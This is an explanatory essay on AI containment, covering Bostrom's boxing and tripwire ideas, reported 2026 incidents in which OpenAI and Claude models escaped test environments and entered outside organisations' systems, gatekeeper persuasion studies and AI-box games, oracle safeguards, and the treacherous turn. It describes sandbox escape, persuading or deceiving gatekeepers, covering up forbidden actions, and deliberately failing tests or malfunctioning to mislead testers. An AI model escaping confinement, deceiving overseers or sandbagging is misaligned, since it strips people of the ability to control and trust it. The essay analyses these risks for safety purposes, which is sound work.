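An unplugged cable carries no data, but a program meant to refuse forbidden requests may let one through if it has a bug. Containment therefore depends on every program that handles the AI's output, including those added for convenience. Large programs usually contain bugs that nobody has noticed, and a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at finding them.

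Several layers of protection help, but perhaps less than they seem to. If each of three layers fails once in a hundred attempts, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. If all three rely on one faulty component, they may fail together once in a hundred attempts. The AI may also learn something from the first layer that helps it get past the second.

Bostrom also suggests a tripwire around the box (p. 137), with detectors that would pick up an escape attempt, such as a radio transmission, and shut the system down. This works even if nobody knows which fault the system would use, as long as the attempt produces something a detector can register. The weak point may be the people who respond to the alarm. The IEET essay reports that Bostrom worries developers will become impatient with a tripwire that keeps stopping their work.

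People can search software for faults systematically, and use AI to do it, in a way they can't with the evolved circuits. This helps as long as the defenders' tools are about as good at finding faults as the system inside. It would help much less against a superintelligence, unless the defenders had another superintelligence they could trust.

### The incidents of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week later it added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. The models were looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability, which they were taking with some of their usual safeguards switched off.

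The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests, first in April. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

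Anthropic's container had a simpler defect than OpenAI's. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software fault that they discovered. Anthropic's models had an internet connection all along, because of a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) attributes the words "broken out" to Anthropic. In its own account, Anthropic uses those words only for OpenAI's models and denies that Claude deliberately tried to escape.

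The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. The second suspected it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. The newest stopped after concluding that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress but warns that three separate accidents are not a controlled comparison.

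### How well the incidents fit Bostrom's route

The OpenAI case is closer to the escape Bostrom imagines. The models met a barrier, looked for a way past it and found a fault that the people in charge didn't know about. Their aim was narrow, and OpenAI at first described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026), OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and judged that the models had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

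In one respect, many of the agents (OpenAI's term for the separate running copies of its models) resembled Bostrom's paperclip maker that can't stop checking. They already had the correct answer, but kept working for days on the mistaken assumption that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. In both cases a remaining doubt about success was enough to keep the system going, though Bostrom's AI doubts whether it has made enough paperclips, while the agents were wrong about a rule.

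They were far from superintelligent, though. Their activity caused an outage in early July, which risked drawing attention to them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, and OpenAI later deactivated the research model mainly responsible. Shutting the model down, as Brian Clegg recommended, still worked. A system as capable as the one in Bostrom's argument would presumably have stayed hidden until nobody could stop it.

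The warnings before the incident support Bostrom's concern about tripwires. OpenAI reports that one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. After the outage in July, security staff closed the holes they knew of, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response had not understood the significance of the earlier observations. This was a failure of communication more than the impatience Bostrom predicted, but the warnings still didn't keep the system off.

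Anthropic's case doesn't involve a plan to escape, and the company considers it closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Yet it fits the radio example well. The designers wrongly believed that the system couldn't act on the outside world, and it did so through a channel they had overlooked, without aiming to escape. A container with such a flaw is dangerous whatever the system's goals are.

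Neither case tested the physical containment that Bostrom describes, because both environments were connected, directly or indirectly, to the internet. OpenAI had allowed a limited connection so that its models could install software, a small example of giving up some isolation to make a system more useful. The incidents are therefore strong evidence against trusting a software boundary around a capable system, but they provide little evidence about a system kept offline in a locked room.

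Anthropic's review also followed Bostrom's advice about surprises. Anthropic became less confident in its own container because another company's had failed, so it checked and found a defect that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about.

### The European Commission's response

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies behind the most advanced models must assess and limit the harm those models could do. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

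Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. By Bostrom's reasoning, no developer should answer that with a plain yes. A more informative question would be how the developer had searched for flaws and how many it had found.

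Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. They could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

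Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The answer matters for containment because Bostrom wants controls in place before a system becomes superintelligent, and a broad exemption would leave much of that period outside the law.

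## Persuading the gatekeeper, and restricting the system to answers

A project could seal every cable and repair every software fault, and somebody would still have to read what the machine wrote. Bostrom warns on page 130 that if the system persuades or tricks a gatekeeper into giving it an internet connection or a robot arm, the box has failed. The argument has four premises:

1. A system is useful only if it communicates.
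2. Somebody has to read what it communicates.
3. Persuasion can change what people do.
4. A superintelligence would persuade better than any person.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since nobody would pay for a machine that never gave them any information. The second has exceptions, because a program can sometimes check the machine's output and show people only the verdict. The third is true in general, although people refuse some requests very reliably. Most pharmacists, for example, would never hand a stranger a lethal dose, however well the stranger argued. The fourth nearly follows from the definition of superintelligence, because persuasion is presumably one of the domains in which such a system would greatly exceed people.

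Even if all four are true, the conclusion also requires that some message that fits through the channel could persuade this particular gatekeeper to perform this particular act. There may be no such message, even for the best persuader in the world. A chess program far stronger than any human still loses if it starts with too few pieces, and restricting the channel similarly reduces the system's options.

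The system is more likely to be released if it can try to persuade many people. Suppose 50 employees could each release it alone, and each has a 1% chance of giving in during a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Requiring two people to agree would help, but less than it seems to, because the first to give in can argue the system's case to the second.

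### Deceiving, arguing, bribing and threatening

Gatekeepers can give in for quite different reasons, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

A system can deceive a gatekeeper who has no wish to release it. An engineer might run a repair program that the system wrote, believing it harmless, and so open a connection. Resolving never to release the system is no protection, because the engineer never faces that decision. A rule against running anything the system has written would help more. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that the UK AI Security Institute had found that an AI agent tried to deceive a real person during a test.

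The system could argue truthfully that, if released, it would cure a disease that kills thousands of people every day, or that a careless rival has nearly finished a machine of its own. A gatekeeper who can't refute this may still be right to refuse to release the system, because one with bad goals would make the same argument. Hearing the argument is therefore almost no evidence about whether the system's goals are good.

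A boxed system has no money for bribes, but it can offer information, such as a diagnosis for the gatekeeper's sick child. It can provide the information before being released, which makes the offer more tempting than an unenforceable promise of wealth afterward.

Threats have a similar weakness to such promises. A confined machine can't hurt its gatekeeper, so a threat works mainly on someone who expects the machine to get out and remember who refused. The exception is a threat to mistreat simulated people, which the machine could carry out while confined. Dividing the power to release the system among several people makes bribes and threats harder to use, because the system has to find something that works on all of them.

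### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky offered to play a boxed AI in role-plays against people who said that no words could make them release one. His rules page lists a game against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and one against David McFadzean in July. Russell would have received $10 for keeping the AI in, and McFadzean $20, but both let it out.

The players type to each other for at least two hours. The person playing the AI may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the story. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced, but has to keep talking. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release it, so the games don't test whether an AI could trick a guard into opening the box by mistake. Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after the second game, though he says he had followed the AI's rules in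 both games.

Some of the rules help the AI. The person playing the AI decides the result of every test inside the story, so a gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer gets one that works. The gatekeeper also can't talk to friends during the game or refer the decision to a committee.

Yudkowsky's essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, played after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

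Both players must keep everything except the outcome secret, unless they agree otherwise. Yudkowsky's reason is that anyone who read a transcript would say the argument would never have worked on them. He has revealed only that he used no special trick and "did it the hard way". His reason for secrecy is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check whether a gatekeeper gave in because of the arguments or to publicise the dangers of AI.

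Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage won as the AI after changing the rules to require the gatekeeper to read and consider what the AI wrote.

Tuxedage then lost two games as the AI, and describes them in a later post. Before the games, Tuxedage put the AI's chance of winning at 90% and 85%, while the gatekeepers put it at 2% and under 1%. Both gatekeepers thought afterwards that they had come close to losing. Tuxedage was unsure what the games proved.

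Datawitch, who wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, had also thought losing was impossible, but gave in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake. One reader who had won as the gatekeeper suspected that people rarely write about such predictable wins. Another reader compared the game to prisons, where inmates talk to guards all day and almost never talk their way out.

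Three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if Yudkowsky had chosen his opponents at random. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". But they are evidence against the claim that people can't be persuaded if they can't think of any words that would persuade them, because several people were sure of this about themselves and turned out to be wrong.

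Yudkowsky's experiments don't show how often a real guard would give in. A superintelligence would have more skill than Yudkowsky and probably more time. But a real guard would believe that the machine might kill everyone, whereas Russell and McFadzean risked $10 and $20.

### Experiments with thousands of people

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later measured AI persuasion on a much larger scale in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They had 900 people debate social and political questions by text for about ten minutes, against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

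When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 26% to 161%. Without the details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage. Even with them, it had none on the topics where people held the strongest opinions.

The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* after discovering a calculation error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a machine needs personal details about its gatekeeper, or that hiding them would protect anyone.

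*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by about 12 points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Giving models information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Telling models to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

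The same experiments suggest that persuasiveness grows slowly with a model's size. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add only about 5 points. But a superintelligence might find methods that no current model uses, so the trend is weak evidence of how persuasive it could become.

The comparison with skilled people came in 2026. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set leading models against several groups of human persuaders, and offered the best people in most groups prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions. The table gives average changes in political opinion, in points out of 100, relative to people who had a neutral conversation:

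| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Change they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent about eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

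The AI's lead seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached group disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

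These results strongly support the fourth premise, at least for text, because models well short of superintelligence already persuade better than experts. The results are also the best practical evidence so far that containment can weaken persuasion by narrowing the channel. But the slowed AI still did as well as the coached debaters, so the restriction only brought it down to expert level.

### Changing an opinion and breaking a rule

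A gatekeeper could come to think more kindly of the system without releasing it. An average change of 13 points may consist largely of small shifts in opinion, while a release requires somebody to go from refusing to agreeing. Some participants did change sides. Of those who at first opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. But they had no duty to resist, and changing a survey answer had no consequences for them. A gatekeeper would have a rule to follow, colleagues to answer to and a standing warning that the system might lie.

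An AI's effect on people's opinions may also be a poor guide to its effect on their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both effects in two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 13 percentage points in the first experiment and 20 in the second. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the researchers found no evidence of a correlation between the two effects across conditions.

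Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the effect on signing came mainly from those who already did. If something similar holds for gatekeepers, the greatest danger may be a guard who already likes the system or thinks its confinement unjust, because the system would only have to persuade that guard to act on an existing opinion.

The comparison with canvassers also measured what participants did. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, they chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to it. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. This is better evidence than a survey answer, but the gift was small and didn't require anyone to break a rule.

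When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading protects a gatekeeper less than it protects a voter, because releasing the system takes a moment and may be impossible to undo.

So the experiments support the claim that a superintelligence would be an exceptional persuader, but they don't show that it could get a trained guard to do something the guard had firmly decided against. A closer test would be to pay guards to follow a strict rule for weeks and make breaking it expensive for them.

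### Text only, and one bit at a time

Informational containment limits what the machine can communicate. If it can send only text, it cannot use a friendly voice or a suffering face to persuade people, but it can still argue, lie and make offers. The IEET essay describes the extreme version, in which people type questions and the machine may answer only "yes" or "no".

A machine that can only answer yes or no can convey far less than one that converses freely. In the experiments with canvassers and debaters, a typical conversation had six turns, so at 294 words per reply the AI wrote about 1,800 words. English carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so that is about 10,000 bits. The yes-or-no machine would need about 10,000 questions to send as much. It also couldn't raise a new subject, such as a cure for the gatekeeper's sick child, unless someone asked about it.

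This protects the gatekeeper from manipulation better than it protects decisions based on the answer. If engineers ask whether a reactor design is safe and build it when the machine answers "yes", a single false answer is enough to cause a disaster. An answer's timing can also carry information, as can the side effects Lampson described in 1973. The project can prevent that by releasing every answer after the same delay.

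People would also want to relax the rule, since an engineer who hears that a design is unsafe will want to know why. Bostrom considers asking an oracle whether it sees a serious flaw in a proposed AI design, and whether it can explain the flaw in twenty words or fewer. He thinks the answers could be valuable but advises against asking too many such questions, because a skilled manipulator might not need many words.

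### Getting useful answers from an oracle nobody trusts

Bostrom thinks an oracle suits boxing well because it needs few channels. He would also like to give it a goal that keeps its effects small. But its makers can't be sure they have succeeded, so several precautions are meant to make even a dishonest oracle useful.

The simplest measure is to allow one question per run. The project starts the oracle from the same saved state each time, lets it answer and then erases everything it has learned. This prevents the oracle from learning which flattery works or building a friendship with someone over many conversations. But the people who question it remember earlier runs and may come to trust it. Their later questions may also reveal what earlier copies answered. Since all copies start with the same goals, one copy might guess what the others had been trying to do and continue it.

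Bostrom also suggests building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. Suppose two oracles each give a false answer 10% of the time, independently. On a yes/no question, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. When they agree, the answer is therefore false about once in 82 cases.

Agreement between oracles is stronger evidence when the question is open-ended. If there are a thousand equally likely false answers, two independent oracles that are both wrong will rarely choose the same one, and an answer they agree on is false only about once in 81,000 cases. The single-bit rule therefore weakens the comparison, because two oracles that are both wrong about a yes/no question must give the same answer.

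Both figures assume that the oracles lie independently, which is doubtful for machines that may share a goal. If both want people to build the same dangerous device, both have a reason to recommend it, even without contact with each other. In the worst case, they lie on exactly the same 10% of questions and always agree, so comparing their answers catches no lies.

When answers can be checked but checking takes a lot of work, Bostrom proposes checking a random sample. If 5% of an oracle's answers were false, the chance that 60 randomly chosen ones would all be correct is 0.95^60, or about 5%. A sample with no false answers is therefore good evidence that most of the rest are correct, provided that people could have checked any of them. Bostrom points out that a dishonest oracle might lie only where it expected that people couldn't check.

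### A proof that nobody has to trust

Some questions are hard to answer but easy to check, and mathematical proof is Bostrom's main example. Suppose a project wants to know whether a conjecture is true. People write the conjecture in a formal language such as Lean, and the oracle writes a proof in the same language. A fairly small program called a kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts it, a light comes on, and the project deletes the proof without reading it.

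The second premise of the gatekeeper argument then fails, because nobody reads what the oracle wrote. The oracle can't flatter or frighten a kernel, which checks only whether each step is valid, whatever the oracle intended. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 shows that this works even when a proof is far too long for anyone to check by hand.

The arrangement can still fail if people write down a slightly different conjecture from the one they meant, because the kernel would then correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. It can also fail if the kernel contains a fault, since an oracle skilled at hacking could write a false proof that exploits it. Using several independently written checkers makes such an exploit harder.

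If the light stays off, the conjecture may be false, or the oracle may have failed to find a proof or decided to withhold one. An oracle could therefore help with some research and secretly hold back the rest, without ever submitting a false proof. Deleting the proofs also discards the explanation of why a theorem is true, which mathematicians usually want. If they read the proofs, the project reopens a text channel.

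The greatest limit is that many questions can't be settled by proof. Nobody can prove from axioms that a new drug is safe, because its safety depends on how human bodies react. A clinical trial can partly check this, but it takes years and finds only the effects that the researchers measure. A proof also doesn't establish what people ought to want.

Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, suggests that people might be able to build a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof, but offers no way to use it to "save the world". That may be a little too pessimistic, because engineers can also prove that a program meets a written specification, and better-verified software would make containers harder to break. But the specification might omit a channel, as the designers of a box omitted radio waves.

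### Answers that do harm when people use them

An oracle that never lies or tries to get out can still cause harm, because people may carry out a plan it gives them. Suppose a health ministry asks for the fastest way to stop an epidemic. The oracle describes an engineered virus that spreads immunity from person to person, and the ministry releases it. The plan meets the request even if the virus makes people infertile ten years later. Bostrom sees the same danger in tool-AI.

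One variation he mentions is an oracle that withholds any answer it predicts would have disastrous consequences. That might have saved the ministry, but somebody must define "disastrous" well enough for the oracle to apply it, which brings back much of the difficulty of specifying a good goal.

The operator may also want to do harm. Bostrom notes that an oracle could give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage. A stronger box may leave fewer people able to notice what the operator asks the oracle.

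LessWrong's *Oracle AI* mentions that predictions can do harm by changing what they predict. If an oracle announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. A prediction that the bank would survive might also have come true. An oracle whose only goal is accuracy has no reason to prefer the prediction of survival, and might choose whichever prediction made the future easier to forecast.

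One proposed remedy is to hide a small random share of the answers and score the oracle only on those. Because nobody has read the answers that are scored, the oracle can't raise its score by influencing readers. The remedy assumes that the oracle's only goal is a high score. It also makes the oracle predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which may differ from what will happen once the depositors have read it.

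### Scientist AI

An oracle with restricted answers may still have goals that depend on what its readers do. As an alternative, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system designed to explain the world without pursuing goals in it, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). One part of the system generates theories that might account for the observations, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving its answers as probabilities.

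For example, suppose a company states that its drug is safe. A language model trained to imitate people might repeat the claim. Scientist AI would instead treat the statement as an event to explain. It might give a probability of 70% to the theory that the company tested the drug properly, in which case the drug is 95% likely to be safe. It might give 30% to the theory that the company hid bad results, in which case the drug is only 40% likely to be safe. It would then estimate the probability that the drug is safe as 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 79%.

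Bengio and colleagues want such a system to help with scientific research, including research on AI safety. It could also guard against harmful actions by other AI systems, by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. A human gatekeeper might be swayed by an offer to advance their career or help their sick child. This guard would have no such personal interests, though it might be fooled in other ways.

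Yudkowsky had objected to the idea of a goalless question-answerer long before, in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose which information to gather and which possible answers to consider. A defender of Scientist AI can reply that a search for accurate theories doesn't have to include plans for acting on the world. That reply is plausible for a program whose search people understand, but it is harder to be confident about a large neural network, since training might produce planning that nobody intended.

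Users could also build an agent around Scientist AI. A short program could ask it which action would be most likely to make a company rich, carry out that action and repeat. Scientist AI would still have no goals of its own, but the combination would pursue wealth much as an agent does. Preventing this would require controlling who may ask questions and what they may connect to the answers, so the system would still need a kind of box.

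Agents also have a commercial advantage, because customers want work done and a system that only estimates probabilities does less of it. Using Scientist AI as a guard partly addresses this, because companies could keep their agents. But the guard would have to judge proposals from agents that might be searching for the harmful action it was most likely to approve.

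## Behaving well until release: the treacherous turn

A project that doesn't know whether its AI is safe could test it before release, much as regulators do with new medicines. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) describes this as the obvious reply to Bostrom. Engineers would keep the AI in a box that contains a simulated world, put it through realistic situations repeatedly, and release it once they were confident that it posed no risk to human life.

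A medicine gains nothing by passing its trial, but Bostrom argues on pages 116 to 119 that an AI might gain a great deal, so a sufficiently intelligent one would behave well until its release whatever its goals were. The treacherous turn comes later, when the AI is too strong for anyone to stop and begins to pursue its own goal openly.

### Why both kinds of AI would pass

In this argument, a friendly AI is one whose goals are good for people. Every other AI is unfriendly, even if it wishes nobody harm. Bostrom's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

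1. The project releases the AI if it behaves well in the box, and corrects or deletes it otherwise.
2. An unfriendly AI can achieve more of its goal after release than after correction or deletion.
3. A sufficiently intelligent AI understands this.
4. Such an AI can also behave as a friendly one would for as long as the test lasts.
5. Therefore, good behaviour in the box is what both a friendly and an unfriendly AI would show.

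Premise 1 just restates the proposal. Premise 2 holds only for goals that reach beyond the test. An AI that wanted as many digits of pi as possible before midnight would gain nothing from a release next month. But an AI that cares equally about every year of the future loses little by waiting. If it behaves for two years and then runs its paperclip factories for a thousand, the wait takes up about 0.2% of the total time.

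Premise 3 requires the AI to know something about its testers, since otherwise it couldn't work out what to show them. A project might therefore try to keep that information from it. That would be hard with a language model, which learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including discussions of how companies test AI.

Premise 4 requires the AI to be able to keep up a pretence. People can do this. Danaher imagines an academic who pretends not to be interested in a colleague's research so that the colleague will reveal it all, and then publishes the ideas first. An AI would have to keep up its pretence under much closer observation, and this is the most doubtful part of the argument.

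### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change people's minds. The odds that the AI is friendly, after it passes, equal the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio: the chance that a friendly AI passes, divided by the chance that an unfriendly one does. Suppose the engineers start with even odds and a friendly AI passes 99% of the time. The result then depends on how often an unfriendly AI passes:

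| Chance that an unfriendly AI passes | Probability that an AI that passed is friendly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 98% | 50.3% |

The AI Bostrom describes belongs at the bottom of the table, where the engineers learn almost nothing from a pass. An ordinary faulty program belongs near the top because it doesn't try to hide its faults.

Running more tests helps less than one might expect. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that the AI is friendly, a 40% chance that it is unfriendly and careless, and a 10% chance that it is unfriendly and a perfect deceiver. The careless kind fails each test with a probability of 20%, and the other two always pass. These invented numbers give the following probabilities:

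| Tests passed in a row | Friendly | Careless | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 68.4% | 17.9% | 13.7% |
| 20 | 82.7% | 0.8% | 16.5% |
| 100 | 83.3% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

Testing is worth doing here because it nearly rules out a careless AI. But the engineers can never become more than 83.3% confident that the AI is friendly, however many tests they run. The probability that it is a deceiver rises as it passes tests, because passing is evidence against carelessness but not against deception.

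### A long record of improvement

On pages 117 and 118 Bostrom tells a story about how sensible people could release such an AI. Early self-driving vehicles crash and military drones hit the wrong targets. Engineers make the systems more intelligent, and the accidents become rarer. This happens in one industry after another, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. By then, those who warned of disaster have been wrong for decades, and large companies and many careers depend on further progress.

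A team then builds an AI that is close to human level and tests it in a closed environment. The AI behaves better than any earlier system, in line with the trend, and the team lets it out.

The people in the story reason from real data, but they mistakenly assume that the trend will continue past the point where the system can plan around them. More intelligence prevents accidents until a system can form such plans, after which it improves the plans. Bostrom's story gives no reason to think that this point is near, but it explains why people might pass it without noticing.

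### Playing dumb and failing on purpose

Bostrom warns on page 119 against reading the idea too narrowly. He describes other strategies besides good behaviour, and adds that a turn could also happen without any deception, if an AI discovered a new way to meet its goal. The deceptive strategies require different kinds of information:

| Strategy | What the AI has to know |
|---|---|
| Behave well | That a test is under way, what the testers count as good behaviour, and that they release systems that pass |
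| Understate its ability | Which results would alarm the testers, and how well they expect it to do |
| Malfunction in a reassuring way | How engineers would explain the fault, and that they would give the next system a similar goal |

An AI could understate its ability by deliberately failing some of the harder tests, so that it doesn't alarm anyone before it is strong enough to win. Danaher calls this playing dumb. The AI has to fail by the right amount. If engineers expect a score of 60% and it could reach 95%, scoring 95% might lead them to tighten its confinement, while scoring 20% might lead them to scrap it or train it further. Training makes the strategy even harder because it changes the system in ways that raise its scores.

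A stranger strategy is for the AI to malfunction on purpose and accept its own destruction. It might break down in a way that seems to reveal why AIs become hostile. The engineers would then delete it, correct the supposed cause in the next system and trust that system more than they should. If they gave the new system much the same goal, the deleted AI's goal would be more likely to be achieved than before. Bostrom's reasoning works because most goals concern the state of the world, regardless of which machine brings it about.

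This plan depends on several guesses about other people, and the AI will not be there to correct any that turn out wrong. If the plan needs four guesses to be right and each is 70% likely, it works about 24% of the time. But an AI that expects to be deleted anyway has little to lose by trying. The example is most useful as a warning to whoever investigates a failure, since a satisfying explanation may be false.

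### Danaher's comparison with belief in God

Danaher objects that Bostrom's reply to testing works like a well-known defence of belief in God. One argument against God's existence begins with suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer burned, unseen, in a forest fire. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only where some greater good required it. The deer's suffering doesn't seem to serve any such good, so it probably doesn't, and God probably doesn't exist. Philosophers called sceptical theists reject the step from "seems pointless" to "is pointless", arguing that people understand very little and that God may have reasons nobody could guess.

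Bostrom rejects the step from "seems benevolent" to "is benevolent" on similar grounds. The AI is cleverer than its testers and may have plans they can't see.

Critics of sceptical theism think it undermines obvious moral judgments. A believer who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree should call an ambulance, but if any suffering may serve an unknown good, the believer can't be sure that helping is right. Danaher sees a similar problem in Bostrom's position. If an AI can hide its intelligence, existing AIs may already be doing so. In 2015, Danaher gave the examples of Google's self-driving car and Watson, an IBM program that had won a television quiz.

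One could conclude that the treacherous turn leads to absurd beliefs and that people should drop or revise the idea. Danaher compares the idea to David Hume's argument that the sun having always risen does not prove it will rise tomorrow. Hume's argument is logically sound, but everyone rightly ignores it in daily life.

One could also accept the treacherous turn and conclude that Bostrom isn't worried enough. In that case people should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system is already pretending to be safe. They couldn't count an AI's benefits in its favour, because its help today may be part of a plan that harms them later. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions. He sees the dispute as being about how likely a scenario has to be before it deserves serious attention, and writers on AI risk have not settled that.

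The comparison with Hume is the weaker part of this objection. Bostrom gives a reason to discount only one kind of evidence, which is behaviour that the AI chooses while it believes people are judging it. The AI may have a motive to behave well and then change, whereas the sun has no motive for rising. Doubting such evidence doesn't require a general doubt about learning from experience, just as someone can distrust a car dealer's praise of a car and still trust a mechanic's report.

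Evidence other than its behavior is enough to rule out a treacherous turn by Watson. Engineers built Watson to answer quiz questions and knew broadly how it found its answers. Nothing in it could have formed a plan to take over the world, let alone hidden one. This argument is weaker for a large neural network, because nobody designed its methods or fully understands them.

Danaher is right, though, that Bostrom doesn't say how much evidence would be enough. Danaher suggests that a risk of 5% or 10% may be worth taking seriously when human extinction is at stake. In the example with three kinds of AI, an AI that passes testing still has a 16.7% chance of being a deceiver. Suppose the engineers have another check that every friendly AI passes but only a quarter of deceivers pass. For an AI that also passes this check, the chance falls to 4.8%. So evidence of safety is possible in principle,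 but the engineers need a check that deceivers often fail.

### Would it slip before it could deceive?

Children lie badly for years before they lie well, so some people expect an AI to go through a similar clumsy stage, in which its testers catch its attempts to deceive them.

This view can hold even if each test is unlikely to expose the AI. If a clumsy deceiver gives itself away in only 5% of tests, the chance that it does so at least once in a hundred independent tests is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. But the engineers must run those tests during the clumsy stage. If the AI enters and leaves that stage between two rounds of testing, they will miss its clumsy attempts. The objection is therefore more convincing if the takeoff is slow.

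Bostrom expects the stage to be short. In a note on page 282 he calls its beginning the "conception of deception", the moment when an AI first realises that it should hide its thoughts. Someone already inspecting its internal processes might see the realisation happen. Afterwards, the AI might quickly conceal that it had had the idea and disguise its further planning as a harmless process.

This seems to underrate the difficulty of disguising one's own thinking, which is much harder than realising that deception would be useful. Nearly every adult knows that lying can help them, but few could control what a brain scanner records while they lie. An AI may find this easier, especially if it can edit its own code, but it would still have to learn how its own mind works before it could hide its thoughts.

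Current systems provide some evidence of a clumsy stage. *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside neural networks, mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. The developers found these attempts, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

A slip also helps only if somebody understands it, and nobody understood OpenAI's early warnings before the July outage. Developers can still waste a warning they understand if they train the system until the visible slips stop, because they then don't know whether they have removed the tendency to deceive or only its clumsiest forms.

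### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 can establish

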